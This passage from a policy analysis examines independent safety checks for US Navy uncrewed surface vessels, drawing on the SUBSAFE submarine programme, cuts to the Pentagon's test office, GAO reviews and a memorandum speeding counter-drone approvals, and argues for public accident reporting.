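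| Accident investigation | The command that ran the vessel, or its superiors | The NTSB, if a civilian ship is involved | No |

Checks are weakest at the level of daily command. The Navy is putting its USVs into new divisions with their own commanders, who can notice a bad sensor and keep a boat in port the same day. But superiors will judge these commanders on how often their boats sail. A destroyer captain faces the same conflict but sails with the ship, whereas a division commander may be ashore when a USV hits a fishing boat. Technicians could offset this conflict if they had the right to report faults to an engineering office outside the division.

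Whether a naval accident gets an outside investigation depends on who else is involved. US law excludes accidents involving only government vessels from the NTSB's marine investigations. The agency could investigate the John S. McCain collision because the other ship was a merchant tanker. If both boats in the 2025 test collision off California counted as government vessels, the Navy could investigate the accident with no outside report to compare with its own.

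### How SUBSAFE separates powers

The US Navy already has a strong system of independent checks for submarines. USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thought a pipe joint had failed and flooded the engine room, salt water had shorted electrical equipment, and the reactor had shut down. Ice then probably blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks.

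Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. At its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in all. The inspection had found the problem, but the schedule took priority, and the ship went to sea with about 95 percent of its joints untested by this method.

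The Navy began the submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, two months after the loss. It divides responsibility among three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships:

- The programme manager controls cost and schedule, and must deliver a submarine that meets the safety requirements.
- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow any exception.
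- The safety and quality assurance office audits the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters itself.

A technical authority is an office that can refuse to certify a system as safe and does not answer to the manager responsible for its cost and schedule. Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and a second office present. Any of the three offices can stop the process until the problem is resolved. For a new submarine, the certifying official is the executive who oversees submarine building, so the final signature is not independent. The safeguard is that both representatives must agree before the official signs.

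Whoever wants a submarine to sail has to prove that it is safe. Workers sign records of each weld, inspection and pressure test. If those records are missing, the Navy can't certify the submarine, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to record the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition. In his slides, *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Navy admiral Duryea says so much checking is needed partly because "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice" and partly because of cost and schedule pressure.

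SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it surface after flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope helps make such strict rules practical.

### How good is the record?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years.

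That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines had been getting safer anyway. Between the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, accidents sank only two, Cochino in 1949 and Stickleback in 1958. That rate would have produced four or five losses in the next 40 years, still more than the one that occurred. But the difference is small enough that chance could explain some of it, and better designs and training probably explain some too.

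In January 2005 the submarine USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died. SUBSAFE could not have prevented the collision because it does not check navigation. But the hull held and the crew managed to surface, which is what the programme is meant to ensure.

SUBSAFE also weakened for a time. A review in the mid-1980s found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up the separate safety office only in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began. Everyone involved now has annual training that includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. A navy will find it harder to maintain that attention for uncrewed boats, because no crew dies when one sinks.

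Safety checks can work without a separate safety office. According to NASA (2003), the organisation that runs the Navy's nuclear reactors considers such an office unnecessary because it has made safety so much a part of everyone's job. But that organisation has worked with its three main contractors for a long time and requires its technical managers to agree to critical decisions. The Navy's USV programme has new suppliers and a new office, so it can't yet rely on similar habits.

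### Would it suit many cheap boats?

Copying SUBSAFE in full would be a poor use of money for most USVs. Suppose certifying a hull costs $4 million. That would add 0.1 percent to the price of a $4 billion submarine, but 10 percent to a $40 million medium USV, and it might exceed the price of a speedboat-sized one. The submarine also carries more than a hundred people. If an empty boat floods in open ocean, the navy loses only the boat, and it may prefer losing one occasionally to inspecting them all.

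A USV is mainly dangerous to people outside it. A version of SUBSAFE for USVs could therefore cover only the functions that protect those people: stopping the engine, avoiding other vessels, accepting orders only from the right controller, keeping the engine off during a tow, and holding fire. The programme manager would be responsible for other functions, such as sonar.

Software also changes what inspectors need to look at. Two welds on the same submarine can differ, so every hull needs its own records. Thirty boats with the same software and settings need only one examination of the code, which takes much less work per boat, but any mistake the examiners miss will be on all 30. The record of changes therefore matters more for these boats than for a submarine, because one update can invalidate the whole fleet's certification at once.

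A navy could inspect a sample of its hulls and engines. If five boats in a batch of 30 have a bad weld, inspecting three at random has about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and inspecting ten has about an 89 percent chance. The inspectors should choose the boats, since a builder would be tempted to offer its best ones.

### Who can say no today?

For years the US Navy struggled with robotic systems because nobody had enough authority to approve them. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) summarises a classified report from March 2025 based partly on interviews with more than 200 officials. Leaders kept changing and roles were unclear. Separate offices for ships, submarines and aircraft funded uncrewed systems from the same budgets as crewed ones, which usually took priority.

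The Navy agreed with the findings and reorganised in late 2025. The Maritime Executive reports that the Navy put about 200 projects from 25 offices under one executive, Rebecca Gassler. This should fix much of the confusion, though GAO still lists its three recommendations as open, including one to define who is responsible for what. The Navy had offices covering all uncrewed systems between 2015 and 2018, but closed them within a few years.

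A single strong executive is not an independent check, because the law gives that executive authority over a portfolio's plans, budgets and execution, which under SUBSAFE would be the programme manager's side. The Navy also needs someone else who can refuse, and that need grows the more clearly one person owns the decision to buy.

The way the Navy buys medium USVs adds to that need. Companies offer finished vessels in a marketplace, so they make most design decisions before the Navy's engineers are involved. An engineer who then finds a dangerous flaw can only ask for an expensive change or reject the boat, and rejecting it is hard if the fleet is waiting. The Navy could reduce this problem by publishing the safety requirements before companies start building and naming the office that will judge whether vessels meet them.

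#### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether weapons work before troops depend on them. The director must approve the test plans and report the results for any programme expected to cost more than about $3 billion to buy or $525 million (in 2020 dollars) to develop, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). The Navy's order for 30 medium USVs seems to be below both limits on its own, because it is worth about $1.2 billion and the companies did much of the development themselves. The director can still add a programme to the office's oversight list, but the office needs enough staff to examine it.

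In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. It had recovered to 45 by that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. The true increase in workload was probably smaller, since some of the 126 posts seem to have been vacant, but the office also lost its contractors.

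The list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

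Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work and would save $300 million a year. Unnamed sources told Defense News that the final trigger was the office's decision to examine Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. Outsiders can't confirm that motive. Whatever the reason, the cuts show a weakness in the arrangement, because the office is independent of the Navy but not of the secretary, who also wants faster deliveries.

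#### Testing by the Navy

The Navy's own tests have different gaps. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (January 2026) found that organisations representing the fleet were not consistently involved in planning the tests. Operators who will have to watch six boats, for example, could say so before testers plan a trial with one. The Navy rejected GAO's recommendation to guarantee the fleet a place in this planning. When GAO made a similar recommendation a month earlier, the Navy replied that it already had a policy telling programmes to work with fleet operators, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The fleet's uneven involvement suggests that this policy isn't enough.

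The Navy also has no clear plan to replace the ageing remote-controlled ship on which it tests defences against incoming missiles. Without that ship, or something like it, the Navy would find it harder to learn how an automatic gun behaves when a real missile is coming.

#### Ten AI projects

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, describes GAO's October review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it was fielded.

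The ten projects were not a random sample, and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. "Don't know" is still a worrying answer, because monitoring needs staff and data links that somebody has to pay for in advance. The tenets are in a memo, which has less force than a formal instruction, so an official can set them aside without breaking a rule.

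The office meant to help with this had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

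### When delay costs lives

Hegseth summed up his case for faster buying in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon still under review can't protect anyone. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers there. Review didn't cause that delay, but a slow review would have had the same effect.

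On 28 September 2026 Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov reports that he told commanders in a memorandum to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should take about 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Approvers should give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

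The Department of War memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and role unless a material change has introduced a new risk. The department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets out these terms and adds that the memorandum does not authorise compromises to safety.

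Both sides of the argument fit into one comparison. A review saves lives overall if:

chance of finding a fatal fault × deaths the fault would cause > lives the system saves per month × months of delay

Suppose a drone defence would save one life every two months, and a four-month review has a 5 percent chance of finding a fatal fault. If the fault would kill 10 people, the review saves half a life on average, but the delay loses two. If the fault could bring down an airliner with 290 people aboard, the review saves 14.5 lives on average and is clearly worth the wait. A two-week review would be worth doing even for the smaller accident, because the delay would lose only a quarter of a life.

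The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows beforehand the chance of finding a fault. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. Troops gain from early delivery, while airline passengers or fishing crews bear some of the danger and have no say in the decision.

Skipping a check can also cause delay. In February 2026, US border personnel at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a Pentagon laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

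### Which checks can go faster?

The simplest way to save time is to run reviews in parallel. If a safety review takes 30 days, a cyber review 30, a radio-frequency review 20 and a legal review 10, they take 90 days in sequence but only 30 in parallel. Each reviewer can still refuse approval, but they have to share their findings, since the safety office may ask for a change that affects the radio.

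Reusing test results is also sensible, and the memorandum's ban on repeat reviews would remove some pointless work. Its effect depends on who decides whether a change is material, because a programme manager has a reason to call every change minor. If the Navy adopted the same rule for USVs, its technical authority should make that decision, perhaps within two days, using a list agreed in advance. A longer hull, a new radar, a higher speed or busier waters could automatically count as material. With the same steering software, a vessel with a longer hull may turn too slowly to avoid a boat that the original vessel would have avoided.

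Deadlines help when reviewers are slow for no good reason, but they can't replace staff. An office with twice as many programmes per person will meet a 10-day deadline by reading less. The memorandum also makes refusing harder than approving. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use. Neither published account mentions a matching requirement for approvals. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals too, and sending a copy of either decision to the test office, would add little time and leave a record for investigators if the system later failed.

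Interim approval is a good compromise for USVs if its limits are strict and enforced. A boat could run for 60 days in one empty training area with an escort while the remaining tests continue. The approval should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Otherwise the fleet will come to depend on the boat, and nobody will want to withdraw it.

GAO recommends involving testers while a programme is still planning what to buy, and testing repeatedly instead of once at the end. Early advice makes it less likely that testers will have to reject a finished boat. But it may also make them reluctant to criticise a plan they helped to write, so someone else should sign the final report.

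GAO wants more use of digital twins, computer models of a vessel that let engineers find some faults before live tests. A model can simulate thousands of encounters in a night, but it contains its makers' assumptions. A digital twin of Royal Majesty's autopilot would probably have included the false assumption about how a GPS receiver reports a lost signal. An independent tester should therefore check the model against trials that its makers did not use to build it.

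The FAA now has a quick, independent check on counter-drone systems. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) describes a November agreement under which the FAA quickly assesses proposed systems. If it thinks the risk is still too high, it can take its own measures, including closing airspace, without the Pentagon's agreement. The Pentagon doesn't have to wait while the two sides argue. The agencies have not published the text, so outsiders can't see how they settle disagreements. At sea, the Coast Guard could do something similar by keeping other boats out of an area where the Navy is testing.

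### What public accident reports would add

The Navy released the first unclassified summary of its Thresher inquiry on 20 June 1963, ten weeks after the submarine sank, according to the Naval Submarine League. Congress began hearings that month. Thresher was the most advanced submarine in the fleet, and the Cold War was at its height. The 2025 accidents involved much less sensitive boats, yet the fullest public explanation came from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

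Public information about testing has also shrunk. The Pentagon's test office took its annual reports off its public website in 2026, although the law requires it to publish them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of past reports online.

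The official's concern is reasonable for some details, such as which jamming frequency makes a boat stop. An enemy would learn much less from a report that a boat's engine started during a tow, that the design had no lockout, and that the navy has since added one. A navy could leave out places, frequencies and ranges, and delay publication until it has fixed the fault.

Shared reports would be most useful to people who can't see each other's records. If one boat from each of the three companies building medium USVs has an unexplained engine start, each company may dismiss its own case as a freak event, but a shared list would show three cases in a fleet of 30. Other navies, ports and civilian operators use similar engines and software, so they could check their own boats too. The Senate's draft database of failures and near misses would collect such cases, but if it were closed, it would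 help only those with access.

People may also report less if they expect blame or publicity. An operator who catches a dangerous turn in time can easily say nothing, because there is no damage to explain. A navy could take reports of near misses in confidence, keep them out of disciplinary cases, and publish only totals along with the hours each type of boat has run. For accidents that hurt someone or destroy a vessel, an investigator from outside the command that ran the boat should write a full account of the causes, and the navy should publish it.
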